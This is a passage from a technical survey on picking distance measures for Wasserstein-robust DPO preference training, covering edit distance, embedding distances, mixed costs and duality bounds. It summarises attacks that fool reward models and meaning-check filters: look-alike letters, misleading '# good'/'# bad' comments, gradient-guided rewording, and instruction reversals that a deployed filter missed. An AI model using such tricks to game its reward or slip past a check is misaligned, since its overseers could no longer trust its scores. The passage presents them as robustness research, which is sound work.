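Real language models use tokenizers that split text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, not into whole words, so a typing error often breaks one familiar token into several rare ones. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) measured the token edit distance for five tokenizer families, divided by the length of the clean text. At a noise level of 0.1, word noise produced distances of 0.09 to 0.11, while character noise produced 0.66 to 0.86, about six to ten times as much. Part of the gap probably arises because character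 noise affects more words. If each letter changes with probability 0.1, about 41% of five-letter words contain an error. But a single misspelled word can also require several token edits, while inserting "not" usually requires one.

A radius chosen for one tokenizer may therefore mean something else for another. The same string can also be split into tokens in several ways, for example with one token for a whole word or one for each letter. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), base models failed to write sensible text after prompts split into single characters, while models with further training did much better. An edit distance should treat both sequences as the same text, which in practice means applying the standard tokenizer to the finished string before counting edits. Counting character edits instead removes the dependence on the tokenizer, but it makes the wrong digit count for even less, since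 it is one edit while "not" and its space are four.

Many designers divide the edit distance by the length of the longer text, so that long responses do not seem far apart just because they are long. In the medicine example, the distance for inserting "not" is then 1/8, or 0.125. In a 400-word response it is about 0.0025. At order 1 with a radius of 0.05, up to 40% of the short responses could gain a "not", and so could all of the long ones. Dividing by length therefore removes most of the protection provided by the limit on the share of changed records.

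Dividing the number of edits $E$ by the longer response's length also breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour cannot be shorter than the direct route. For example, the token sequences "ab" and "aba" are one edit apart, as are "aba" and "ba", so each pair has a normalized distance of 1/3. But "ab" and "ba" are two edits apart, which gives a normalized distance of 1, more than 1/3 + 1/3. The formula $2E/(|a|+|b|+E)$, where $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the two lengths, gives a normalized distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. It still assigns a small distance to two long texts that differ only by a negation.

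### Charging more for some edits

A designer can give each edit its own weight, with low weights for changes to punctuation or spelling and high weights for changes to negations, digits and units. The high weights must apply to insertions and deletions as well as replacements. If replacing "10" with "70" has a weight of 20, but deleting a number and inserting a number have a weight of 1 each, the edits with the lowest total weight are deleting "10" and inserting "70", for a total of 2.

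Research on small edits suggests which tokens to protect. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a benchmark of French inputs with surface errors, rules out edits that delete a negation, change a number, or add, delete or move a whole word. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tested six models on altered programming prompts and recorded the loss or gain of a negation separately from the token edit distance. Changing a single polarity or unit could reverse the task, yet fewer than half of the models adapted to it. When the prompts lost 90% of their tokens, about 85% of the generated programs still passed the original tests. The number of edits poorly predicted how much the task or the models' output changed.

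A list of protected words will always have gaps. "You should avoid taking 10 mg a day" reverses the advice without a word like "not" or "never", and it is only two edits from the original. Synonym-only substitution is stricter. It allows each word to change only into a few listed alternatives and assigns an infinite distance to every other change. This excludes the inserted "not", the wrong digit and "avoid taking", but it also excludes the paraphrase, which changes the structure of the sentence. Synonyms also depend on context, since "correct" can replace "right" in "the right dose" but not in "the right arm".

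*AdaptDel* (2025) defines edit distance for any chosen subset of insertion, deletion and substitution, so a designer can match the cost to the expected shift. Allowing only deletions, for example, would suit a setting where the expected fault is truncated text. A long response can then become a short one but not the reverse, so the cost is not symmetric. A transport ball can still use it, because the ball depends only on the cost of moving from the collected records to other responses.

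### Searching for the worst edit

Training against an edit ball requires finding the worst text near each record. If a penalty of $\lambda$ per edit replaces the fixed budget, the worst text is the one that maximizes the loss minus $\lambda$ times the number of edits. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a 200-token response has about 40 million neighbors at one edit (about 20 million substitutions, about 20 million insertions and 200 deletions) and hundreds of trillions at two. Checking each neighbor requires running the model. Because tokens are discrete, a small step along the gradient does not lead to another text.

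Practical methods search a small part of this set. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) finds the tokens whose embeddings have the largest gradients, uses GPT-4o to reword the response at those positions without changing its meaning, and repeats until the reward model reverses its preference. Any such search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), one training method seemed to protect fairly well against the standard attack, but considerably less well when the attack searched more deeply and tried more variants.

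Certification replaces the search with a proof that no text within a given number of edits changes the model's answer. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) develops a method for small convolutional classifiers that read text character by character. The method computes an upper bound $G$ on how much one edit can change the gap between the scores of two classes. This bound is a Lipschitz constant with respect to edit distance. If the correct class leads every other class by at least $g$, no combination of $\lfloor g/G\rfloor$ edits can change the answer. For example, if the lead is 0.5 and $G=0.2$, no two edits can change the answer.

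In one experiment on AG-News, a dataset of news items sorted by topic, the most accurate configuration of the classifier labeled 74.8% of items correctly. Testing every one-edit variant, up to 85,686 per item, showed that 62.1% of items were labeled correctly for all of these variants. The certificate proved this for 38.8% of items, and proved robustness to two edits for 13.9%. Certification took about 0.01 seconds per item, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive test. A heuristic attack came within 0.2 percentage points of the exhaustive result, so partial searches can be accurate for small models and single edits.

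The guarantee came with lower accuracy. On movie-review sentiment, one unconstrained classifier reached 87.2%, while the version trained for certification reached 66.6%, not far above the 55.7% of a classifier that always gives the same answer. Longer sentences were easier to certify, with certified sentences averaging 127 characters and the rest averaging 98. This gives some support for dividing the distance by length when the task is sentiment, where one character matters less in a longer text. The same reasoning does not apply to a dose, because an incorrect dose is as serious an error in a long answer as in a short one.

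The method does not cover tokenizers or transformers, the architecture of current language models. *AdaptDel* instead uses randomized smoothing, in which a classifier labels many randomly shortened copies of a text and the most common label is the output. It also certifies a classifier's label. A DPO margin is harder to bound because it adds up log-probabilities over two whole responses, and one improbable token can change the sum greatly.

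The guarantee itself is also questionable for preferences, because a certificate covers every edit in the ball, including those that should change which response is preferred. For example, a proof that a model's preference survives any one-word edit would also prove that the model still prefers a response after its stated dose changes from 10 to 70. Certification against plain edit distance makes sense for classifying news by topic, since changing one character rarely changes the topic. For preference data, it would need a distance that places edits that alter the meaning outside the ball.

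### How text changes alter preference scores

Tests of reward models give the most direct evidence on how wording affects judgments of quality. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 transformations to pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test set, and measured how often ten reward models scored the better response higher. The transformations aimed to preserve either the meaning or at least the correct ranking. For three of the models, with original accuracies of about 91%, 83% and 92%, the drop in accuracy depended little on how much the text visibly changed.

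| Transformation | What changes | Skywork Reward 8B | Skywork Reward 27B | Skywork Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a word | one random word in each text | −2 points | −4 | −1 |
| Keyboard typos | one letter in 30% of words | −4 | −17 | −2 |
| Paraphrase | much of the wording | −16 | −15 | −10 |
| Look-alike letters | nothing a reader can see | −32 | −20 | −32 |

Replacing Latin letters with look-alikes from other alphabets gives the model different tokens, though the text looks the same to a reader. Deleting one word is the closest of the four changes to a one-edit ball, and it did the least harm. But a random deletion is much milder than the worst edit. When Wu and colleagues added the comment "# bad" to each line of the correct program and "# good" to each line of the incorrect one, one model's accuracy fell from 96% to 10%.

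A larger audit found that sensitivity to wording is common but not universal. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 26 reward models on chat comparisons under ten kinds of change, and measured how far each model's confidence in the preferred response fell. The fall was statistically significant in 20 models when key words in the responses were replaced with synonyms, in 22 when the responses were translated, and in 11 when typing errors were added to the prompt. The largest average fall for synonyms was 0.45 standard deviations of the paired differences. Two of the models were trained with DPO and score a response by its log-probability ratio, from which the DPO margin is calculated. One of these, Tulu 2 13B, showed no significant fall under any of the ten changes. The other, SOLAR 10.7B, showed falls under synonyms and translation, and especially when responses were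 lengthened or restructured.

Zang and colleagues also trained language models with ten of the reward models, in both clean and altered conditions. Language models trained with reward models that were more sensitive to the changes lost more quality in the altered conditions, with a rank correlation of −0.88.

Other tests show that the result depends on the type of judge. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that judge recorded behavior against a written instruction, rewording the instruction while keeping the recording the same. One kind of rewording switched some general-purpose models' verdicts between failure and success on more than half of the recordings. Models trained to give rewards were much more consistent. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) examined two process reward models, which score the steps of a solution. Rephrasing changed the reward by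 less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases, but both models still gave high rewards to some solutions with inserted errors. Insensitivity to wording is therefore not evidence that a model detects changes in content.

The smallest errors are not always the hardest to notice. *C2-Faith* (2026) asked language models to find a faulty step in a chain of reasoning. The models detected 93% to 95% of the changes to a single quantity or sign. Moderate rewrites, which kept much of the original wording, were the hardest to detect. These models can distinguish 10 from 70, so a distance that treats the two as close discards a difference they can already detect.

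Wu and colleagues tried to reduce sensitivity to rewording without using a ball. They had a language model paraphrase each training response and penalized the squared difference between the original's score and the paraphrase's. On ordinary chat comparisons, the average loss of accuracy across all transformations fell from 15.3 to 7.9 points, although accuracy on the original pairs also fell, from 93.6% to 90.5%. Adding the paraphrases as extra training data without the penalty reduced the loss only to 12.2 points. The penalty also helped against changes not seen in training. But the paraphrases were not strictly guaranteed to keep the original meaning, so some may have taught the model to treat responses with different meanings as equivalent. A paraphrase of a long response can be hundreds of edits from the original, and an edit ball of radius 0.05 allows almost no records to move that far.

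### Training pairs a few tokens apart

In DPO, a small edit distance between two responses can also be a warning sign about a training pair. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Pal and colleagues' 2024 paper on the Smaug models linked this problem to pairs with a small edit distance relative to their length. It proposed an extra loss term to help keep the preferred response's probability from falling. Pairs with a small edit distance also take the fewest edits to reverse by swapping the two responses.

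Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, tested whether edit distance predicts the fall in the preferred response's probability. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, by similarity and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five levels of the ranking. When they ranked by normalized edit distance, the preferred responses became more likely at almost every level, and the few decreases were minor. When they ranked by a score based on the model's internal vectors for the two responses, the groups were ordered exactly by how much probability the preferred responses lost. UltraFeedback contains general instructions and answers, so even its closest pairs probably differ by many tokens, which makes the result weaker evidence about pairs that differ by a single digit.

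Edit distance does not capture similarity in meaning. "No", "Never" and "Yes" are all one substitution apart, but "No" and "Never" are close in meaning and "Yes" is the opposite answer. In the same work, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often sharply increased the probability of "Yes". The effect also occurred with full responses. After DPO training on pairs that mostly consisted of two refusals of an unsafe request, the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs that were least similar by a length-normalized version of the internal score prevented this drop. *DPO-Shift* (2025) likewise attributes the loss of probability to similarity in meaning between the chosen and rejected responses.

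### When an edit cost is the right choice

Edit distance suits shifts that consist of a few local changes and do not affect which response is preferred. Typing errors, scanning errors and variations in punctuation are the clearest cases. A character-level distance usually describes them better than a token-level one, because a single typo then counts as a single edit. Changes to numbers, negations and units should have an infinite distance unless the designer can correct the label.

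In code and mathematics, a program can check many of the edited answers. Renaming a variable in a correct program may take dozens of edits and leaves its behavior unchanged, while replacing "==" with "!=" takes one edit and may break it. Running the tests distinguishes these two changes, and the training procedure can then discard the broken program or give it a new label.

Edit distance is unsuitable when the expected shift is a different style, a different language or a freer choice of words. A radius large enough to include those changes also allows an added "not" or a wrong digit in every record.

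## Measuring the distance between responses by embeddings

Edit distance checks only whether two tokens are identical, so it can place a paraphrase as far away as unrelated text. An embedding distance compares vectors instead, in the hope that texts with similar meanings have nearby vectors. The Wasserstein ball then depends on whether the embeddings are the vectors that a language model looks up for single tokens, the hidden states that it computes from them, or the vectors that a separate encoder assigns to whole texts.

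### Token vectors

The first layer of a language model stores one vector $e(t)$ for each token $t$ in its vocabulary. For two responses $a$ and $b$ of the same length $n$, the simplest distance is

$$d_{\text{tok}}(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert e(a_i)-e(b_i)\rVert^2}.$$

Tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors. This brings synonyms together, but it can also bring together opposites, such as "safe" and "dangerous", or two different doses. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that the vectors of number tokens encode the integers they stand for. The vectors for "10" and "70" therefore differ systematically, though the difference may be small compared with the distance between other words.

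Comparing responses position by position always gives different token sequences a nonzero distance, as long as no two tokens share a vector, but it handles insertions poorly. Adding "not" to "You should take 10 mg a day" pushes every later word one place to the right, so six positions differ. Replacing "10" with "70" changes one position, and the paraphrase "The correct daily dose is 10 mg" changes all seven. Aligning the two texts first, as edit distance does, avoids this problem. Each substitution then adds the distance between the two tokens' vectors.

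Averaging the token vectors also removes the need for alignment, but it discards word order. "The pill is safe, not dangerous" and "The pill is dangerous, not safe" contain the same tokens, so the distance between their averages is zero. Averaging also makes a small change count for less in a longer response. Replacing "10" with "70" in a dose moves the average by 1/7 of the distance between those two token vectors in a seven-token response, and by 1/400 of it in a 400-token response.

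### Hidden states

Each later layer of the model computes a hidden state at each position that depends on all the text up to that position, including the prompt. The same two responses can therefore be close after one prompt and far apart after another.

A designer has to choose a layer and a way of combining the states at different positions. Using only the final position is a poor choice at the last layer, where the state is used to predict the next token. After a complete response, that token is usually the end marker, so the final states for "10 mg" and "70 mg" may be almost the same. Summing the states at all positions keeps more information, but the sum grows with the length of the response.

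Different texts can have the same hidden state, and rounding can merge states that differ slightly. The distances also have no natural scale. A language model computes its next-token scores as $Wh$, where $h$ is the last hidden state and $W$ is a matrix of weights. Replacing $h$ with $Ah$ and $W$ with $WA^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $A$, keeps every probability the same but can change which responses are close, so two models with identical outputs can define different balls.

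### Sentence vectors

A sentence encoder is a separate model that converts a whole text into one vector, usually so that texts on related subjects have nearby vectors. Users normally compare these vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which ignores their lengths. One minus the cosine is not a metric because it violates the triangle inequality. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the distance from the first to the third is 1, but the distances from the first to the second and from the second to the third add up to only 0.59. Scaling every vector to length one and taking the Euclidean distance gives $\sqrt{2-2\cos}$, which satisfies the triangle inequality.

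Different responses can have a distance of exactly zero. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) tested an encoder that reads only the first 1,024 tokens, so two responses that differ only after that point have the same vector. Some responses within the limit must also share a vector, because there are more possible responses than vectors. This encoder's vectors contain 320 numbers, which at 16 bits each allow at most $2^{5120}$ different vectors, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about $2^{8300}$ sequences of 500 tokens.

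An embedding vector has the same size for a sentence and for an essay, so changing one word tends to change the vector less in a longer text. Adeola chose an encoder that uses the state at the last token, because averaging over all tokens might dilute a small factual change.

### Points that match no text

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is embedded as 100,000 points in a continuous space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so almost every point in the space corresponds to no token. A small example with invented two-dimensional vectors shows how this affects a ball.

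| Token | Vector | Distance from "10" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 70 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 |
| ten | (1.2, −0.9) | 1.5 |

Suppose the embedding of the dose "10" can move by at most 0.5, the record's margin is 0.5, and the margin falls by 2 for each unit of the second coordinate. The worst point is then (0, 0.5), where the margin is −0.5 and the DPO loss has risen from 0.474 to 0.974. No token has this embedding. The nearest token is still "10", so rounding to a real token restores the original text. The original is the only point in the ball that corresponds to text a person could write.

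If the limit rises to 1, the ball also includes "70" but still excludes the harmless "ten". In a real model the order could be different, so a designer would have to measure it.

If the limit applies to the average movement rather than to each record, a radius of 0.05 at order 1 would allow up to 5% of records to change "10" to "70". Methods that follow the gradient mainly search small movements of every record. Jian and Yang perturb prompts in this way, adding a continuous vector to the prompt embedding without requiring the result to match any prompt.

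Including points that correspond to no real text makes the worst case more conservative. The largest loss over all points in a ball is at least as large as the largest loss over the real texts in it, so a bound on the loss over all points also holds for those texts. If the original response is the only real text in the ball, the bound covers no other text, and any benefit depends on whether the lower sensitivity extends to real texts outside the ball. Annotators also cannot check the label at a point with no corresponding text, because they have nothing to read.

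Responses pose a further difficulty because each response token enters the DPO loss twice, as a target to predict and as context for the tokens after it. Moving the token's input vector changes only the context. At (0, 0.5), the target would still be "10", but the model would predict the following tokens from a vector that is not the embedding of "10".

The changes that a given radius allows also depend on the length of the response. With the Euclidean distance over a whole response, a radius of 1 allows either one complete change from "10" to "70" or a shift of about 0.07 in the embedding of each of 200 tokens.

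The DPO loss is defined only for text, so it has no value at a sentence vector that no text produces. It depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, which an encoder's vector does not determine. A trainer who uses this distance therefore has to generate candidate texts, measure each one's distance from the original, and compute the loss on those within the allowed distance.

### When the trained model supplies the distance

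If the vectors come from the model in training, the transport cost depends on the parameters $\theta$, and the robust problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{P:\,W_p^{(\theta)}(P,P^\circ)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\,[\ell(z;\theta)],$$

where $W_p^{(\theta)}$ uses the distance given by the current model. Every update then changes both the model and the set of distributions it trains against.

When the distance is measured with the embeddings being trained, training can lower the worst-case loss without making the model more robust. Suppose that training doubles all the token vectors and adjusts the later layers so that the model's outputs stay the same. The distance from "10" to "70" rises from 1 to 2. At order 1 with a radius of 0.05, the share of records in which "10" can be changed to "70" then falls from 5% to 2.5%. This lowers the worst-case loss, although the model's outputs on real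 text are unchanged. WDPO's penalty at the embedding layer allows this unless the developer freezes that layer.

If two tokens' vectors become more similar during training, the ball allows more swaps between them. The same radius can therefore cover a different set of texts at the end of training than at the start, and two runs with the same radius can train against different sets.

Taking the vectors from a frozen model removes these effects. DPO already needs a frozen reference model to compute the margin, so a fixed distance requires little extra computation. Freezing the model keeps the ball fixed during training, but does not guarantee that the distance is a good one.

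### Negation, facts and quality

Recent tests of sentence encoders show that small changes in wording often move the vector less than a faithful paraphrase does. For each of 8,327 test texts, Adeola had a language model write a paraphrase that kept the facts and a near-copy with one fact changed, such as beryllium for magnesium. The encoder placed the near-copy closer to the original in 99.58% of cases.

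The average cosine was 0.992 for the near-copies and 0.827 for the faithful rewrites, which correspond to distances of about 0.127 and 0.588. If every record had neighbors at these distances, an order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius 0.05 would include distributions with a false fact inserted into up to 39% of records, or with up to 8.5% of records faithfully rewritten. At order 2 the limits are 15% and 0.7%. Part of the gap arises because the rewrites were about five times as long as the originals. But even in the quarter of cases with the least expansion, the rewrite's cosine was on average 0.12 lower than the near-copy's.

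Results on negation are more mixed. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tests whether encoders place a sentence closer to its paraphrase or to an automatically generated negation, using sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. In one example, eight of nine encoders placed the negation of "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" closer to the original than a paraphrase was, and the ninth placed them equally close. Over the whole set, the paraphrase was closer in 77% of cases for pairs rated between 0.8 and 1. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer in 52%.

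The distance between two responses depends heavily on the encoder. Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, added either a negation or an article to sentences, one word in each case. With GroNLP, a model for Dutch, the negation moved the vectors of short Dutch skill descriptions much farther than the article did, and the two distributions of similarity overlapped by only 2%. With FastText, an older method, the negation moved the vectors less than the article did.

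Part of the problem is that a reversal usually keeps most of the words while a paraphrase replaces them. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) separated the effect of shared words from the effect of meaning. In all 180 comparisons using ordinary examples, reversing an instruction moved the vector less than paraphrasing it did, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. When Frias matched the number of shared words, the reversal moved the vector more in 29 of 36 comparisons. The test set had only ten original sentences for each of two tasks.

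Encoders can therefore register a reversal, but what a Wasserstein ball contains depends on the unmatched distances. The worst case can involve any text close enough to the original, and a reversal that shares nearly all its words with the original is much closer than a restatement. Frias examined a deployed filter meant to detect rewrites that changed the meaning of an instruction, and it caught none of 56. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" gave a cosine of 0.961, a distance of 0.28. The filter's scores were worst for changes from "must" to "should" and for altered quantities.

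Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested how well embeddings capture quantities. They gave 13 encoders a question such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers that differed only in the number, 20% or 5%. The encoders placed the correct answer closer to the question in 54% of cases on average, where guessing would give 50%. The best result was 74%, for decimals such as 0.8, and performance on four-digit integers was at chance. The test does not directly measure the distance between the two answers, but it shows that embeddings rarely place a number usefully in relation to a stated limit, which a distance between responses about doses would need to do.

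The same pattern appears in explanations. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) used five correct statements about the work done by a Carnot engine, each with three similarly worded but flawed versions. Their embeddings were grouped by wording, so each correct statement was near its own flawed versions and not near the other correct statements.

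Embeddings contain information about quality. In *Reusing Embeddings* (2025), reward models trained on vectors from Gemma 2B matched or beat reward models based on full language models when the preference labels were very noisy. But a trained reward model can rely on the few directions that matter for quality, whereas Euclidean distance gives every direction equal weight, so two responses can differ clearly in quality and still be close in Euclidean distance.

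The distance between embeddings carries some information about opinions. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) found that participants in online deliberation were more likely to approve statements close to their own. People who share a position may also share vocabulary, so the result does not establish that the encoder represents the position itself.

Developers can improve the distance by changing the encoder. Adeola trained one on triplets of an original, a faithful rewrite and a false near-copy. After training, rewrites were on average closer to the original than near-copies were, but the rewrite was closer in only 29% of triplets, up from 0.4%. The new encoder was also worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another, because it treated omitted details as errors. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) takes a similar approach to negation and hedging.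 Cao leaves the encoder unchanged and gives more weight to the coordinates that best separate paraphrases from negations. A designer of a transport cost could do the same with edits that do and don't change the annotators' verdict.

### The geometry of the DPO update

Hidden states also affect what DPO training does to a pair of responses. The score with which Razin and colleagues predicted falls in the preferred responses' probability, mentioned in the previous section, is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

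$$\text{CHES}=\langle S^+,S^-\rangle-\lVert S^+\rVert^2.$$

Here $S^+$ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and $S^-$ is the same sum for the rejected response. A DPO step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. If their hidden states point in similar directions, the part of the step that lowers the rejected response's probability also pushes down the preferred response's. Razin and colleagues derived the score from a simplified model of training that treats the hidden states as free parameters.

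The effect can be large even for single-word responses. Training Llama 3 8B on one prompt to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to a low of 0.03, averaged over ten runs.

Razin and colleagues also ranked pairs by the inner product of the two final hidden states, taken after the last token of each response. Like edit distance, this ranking failed to identify the harmful pairs, and preferred responses became more likely at almost every level of similarity. A possible reason is that the definitions of $S^+$ and $S^-$ exclude the final state, which the model doesn't use to predict any of the response's tokens.

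CHES is not a distance. Suppose the sums are single numbers and $S^+=1$. An identical response has $S^-=1$ and a score of 0, but a response with $S^-=2$ has a score of 1, so it counts as more similar than an exact copy. This happens in practice with long rejected responses. In Llama 3 8B, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden states were positive, so extra tokens in the rejected response tend to raise the score. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses can also change the score.

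These experiments show that the DPO update depends on a geometry that token edits do not capture, but not which geometry a transport cost should use. CHES compares two responses in the same record, while a transport cost compares an observed record with one that might replace it. Razin and colleagues did not alter any responses or build an ambiguity set, so a high score is no evidence that annotators would accept one response in place of the other. Two refusals tended to score as similar, as did two answers that complied with the request, so an answer giving the correct dose and one giving a wrong dose could easily score as similar too.

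### A token cost that regularizes the policy

*Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na et al., 2026) uses token vectors to compare two language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the penalty for drifting from the reference model is normally a KL divergence. If the reference model gives "cat" a high probability, this penalty can be as large for moving probability to "kitten" as for moving it to "table".

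Their method replaces this penalty with a transport distance between the two models' next-token distributions at each position. This distance weights the probability moved from one token to another by the Euclidean distance between their embeddings. The embeddings come from the model after supervised fine-tuning and stay frozen. For each token, the method keeps the 512 nearest neighbors and treats all others as infinitely far away.

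Solving the exact transport problem at every position would take too long, so Na and colleagues add an entropy term that favors spread-out transport plans. A simple algorithm can then find the plan by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix. The solution also gives each token $t$ a number $\phi_t$, and training subtracts $\beta\phi_t$ from the reward whenever the model generates that token. The whole calculation adds 2.5% to training time.

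With Gemma 2B, the new penalty achieved win rates of 0.608 on summaries and 0.616 on dialogue against the KL penalty, as judged by GPT-4o. Cosine distance gave 0.644 on summaries, but the difference from 0.608 is within the variation between repeated evaluations. Training Gemma 2B with vectors from the larger Gemma 7B gave only 0.556, which suggests that a better model does not necessarily provide a better distance. CodeGemma 7B solved 8.79% of programming problems at the first attempt, up from 8.32%.

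The method compares possible next tokens after the same text, not complete responses, and it has no worst-case distribution of preference records, so it is not an ambiguity set. If the vectors for "10" and "70" are too close, the regularizer penalizes the model only slightly for shifting probability from one dose to the other. In an ambiguity set, the same error adds records that mark the wrong dose as preferred. The win rates support using token vectors to measure drift between models, but they do not test using them to define an ambiguity set.

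### Choosing between edit, embedding and mixed costs

A mixed cost can combine an embedding distance with a rule about which content must stay the same. One version is

$$d_Y(y,y')=\begin{cases}\lVert f(y)-f(y')\rVert+\varepsilon\,E(y,y') & \text{if the protected content matches,}\\ \infty & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $f$ is a frozen sentence encoder, $E$ is the edit distance and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The edit term ensures that distinct texts never have a distance of zero. Protected content could be the list of numbers, units and negations in the response. The inserted "not" and the wrong dose are then infinitely far from the original, while the paraphrase has a finite distance because it keeps "10 mg" and adds no negation.

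Like the list of protected words for edit distance, this one would miss "avoid taking". The rule must also record what each number refers to, because "Take 10 mg of A and 20 mg of B" and "Take 20 mg of A and 10 mg of B" contain the same amounts.

A learned check could replace the list, but it needs testing on text from a new source. Frias tried to detect changed instructions with a rule that combined cosine similarity and word overlap. Its balanced accuracy was 0.750 on one set of examples and 0.533 on a separately written set; guessing gives 0.5. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did no better on the second set.

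| Cost | Shift it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | typing errors, scanning errors, truncated text | a wrong digit is closer than a paraphrase |
| Token vectors | replacing single words with near-synonyms | opposites and numbers may be close, and most points match no text |
| Hidden states of a frozen model | small numerical disturbances inside the model, such as rounding | closeness depends on the layer and has no fixed meaning for readers |
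| Sentence vectors | new wording or topics where small factual details do not decide the preference | shared words can outweigh a reversal or a false fact |
| Mixed cost | paraphrase, a new style or translation, with the facts unchanged | only as reliable as the check on protected content |

A mixed cost also needs a larger radius than a cost meant for typing errors. If a typical faithful rewrite is at a distance of 0.588, as in Adeola's data, rewriting one fifth of the records at order 1 requires a radius of about 0.12. With a plain embedding cost, a ball of that size could allow a false fact in more than 90% of the records, so the check on protected content has to exclude those changes.

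None of these text costs describes users who would judge the same responses differently. That shift needs a budget for label flips.

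## Turning the worst case into a gradient or Lipschitz penalty

Even after the transport cost and radius are chosen, the robust problem contains a maximum over every distribution in the ball, which no training run can evaluate directly. Duality turns that maximum into a separate search around each record, and this step is exact even for text. WDPO replaces the search with a penalty on how fast the loss changes as the input changes. This gradient penalty is an approximation for inputs that vary continuously, and on text it can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

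### A price per unit of transport

Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, proved the duality result that robust DPO relies on. For training records $z_1,\dots,z_n$, it reads

$$\sup_{P:\,W_p(P,P^\circ)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(z)]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_z\big[\ell(z)-\lambda\,d(z,z_i)^p\big]\Big\}.$$

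The left side limits the average transport. The right side replaces this limit with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of $d^p$, so a change to a record counts only if it raises the loss by more than the penalty.

Every $\lambda \ge 0$ gives an upper bound on the worst case. Any distribution in the ball can be produced by a transport plan under which $d(z,z_i)^p$ averages at most $\rho^p$. When the plan moves $z_i$ to $z$, the loss $\ell(z)$ is at most the supremum for record $i$ plus $\lambda\,d(z,z_i)^p$. Averaging over the plan shows that the expected loss is at most the average of these suprema plus $\lambda\rho^p$. Gao and Kleywegt prove that the lowest of these bounds over $\lambda$ equals the worst case.

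Suppose each of ten records has one possible change, at distance 1. The change raises the loss by 0.8 on one record, by 0.5 on another and by 0.2 on each of the other eight. At order 1 with radius 0.1, the total distance moved across the ten records can be at most 1. The average loss rises most, by 0.08, when all of that distance goes to the record whose loss rises by 0.8. The dual formula gives the following increases.

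| Price $\lambda$ | Budget term $\lambda\rho$ | Average net gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

Every dual multiplier between 0.5 and 0.8 gives the exact answer. If the radius rises to 0.15, half the mass of the record whose change is worth 0.5 also moves, and the increase is 0.105. Gao and Kleywegt show that whenever a worst-case distribution exists, there is one that splits at most one record and moves each of the others as a whole or leaves it in place.

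The theorem holds for any metric on a complete, separable space and any upper semi-continuous loss, meaning one whose value at a point is never below the limit of its values at nearby points. Both conditions hold on a finite set of texts, so the theorem covers edit distance. On an unbounded space, the loss must also grow no faster than $d^p$, since otherwise moving a tiny share of mass very far would make the worst case infinite. The DPO loss grows no faster than the size of the margin, so $p = 1$ is enough if the margin grows at most in proportion to distance.

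A squared loss may need a Wasserstein distance of order 2. In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells (2026) use a squared loss to train the difference between two log-ratios to match a difference in reward. If the error could grow without limit in proportion to distance, the worst-case loss over an order-1 ball of any positive radius would be infinite.

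### Order 1 and the Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the largest change in the loss per unit of transport cost, over all pairs of possible records. At a price of $\lambda=L$, no change raises the loss by more than it costs, so the supremum for each record is simply its own loss. The dual formula then gives

$$\sup_{P:\,W_1(P,P^\circ)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(z)]\le\frac1n\sum_i\ell(z_i)+\rho L.$$

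This bound requires no gradient and holds for any metric. It is exact only if changes to the training records can use the whole budget while raising the loss at the rate $L$. In the ten-record example, if 0.8 is the largest rate anywhere, the penalty at radius 0.1 is 0.08, which matches the true worst-case increase. At radius 0.2 the penalty is 0.16, but the two best changes raise the average loss by only 0.13.

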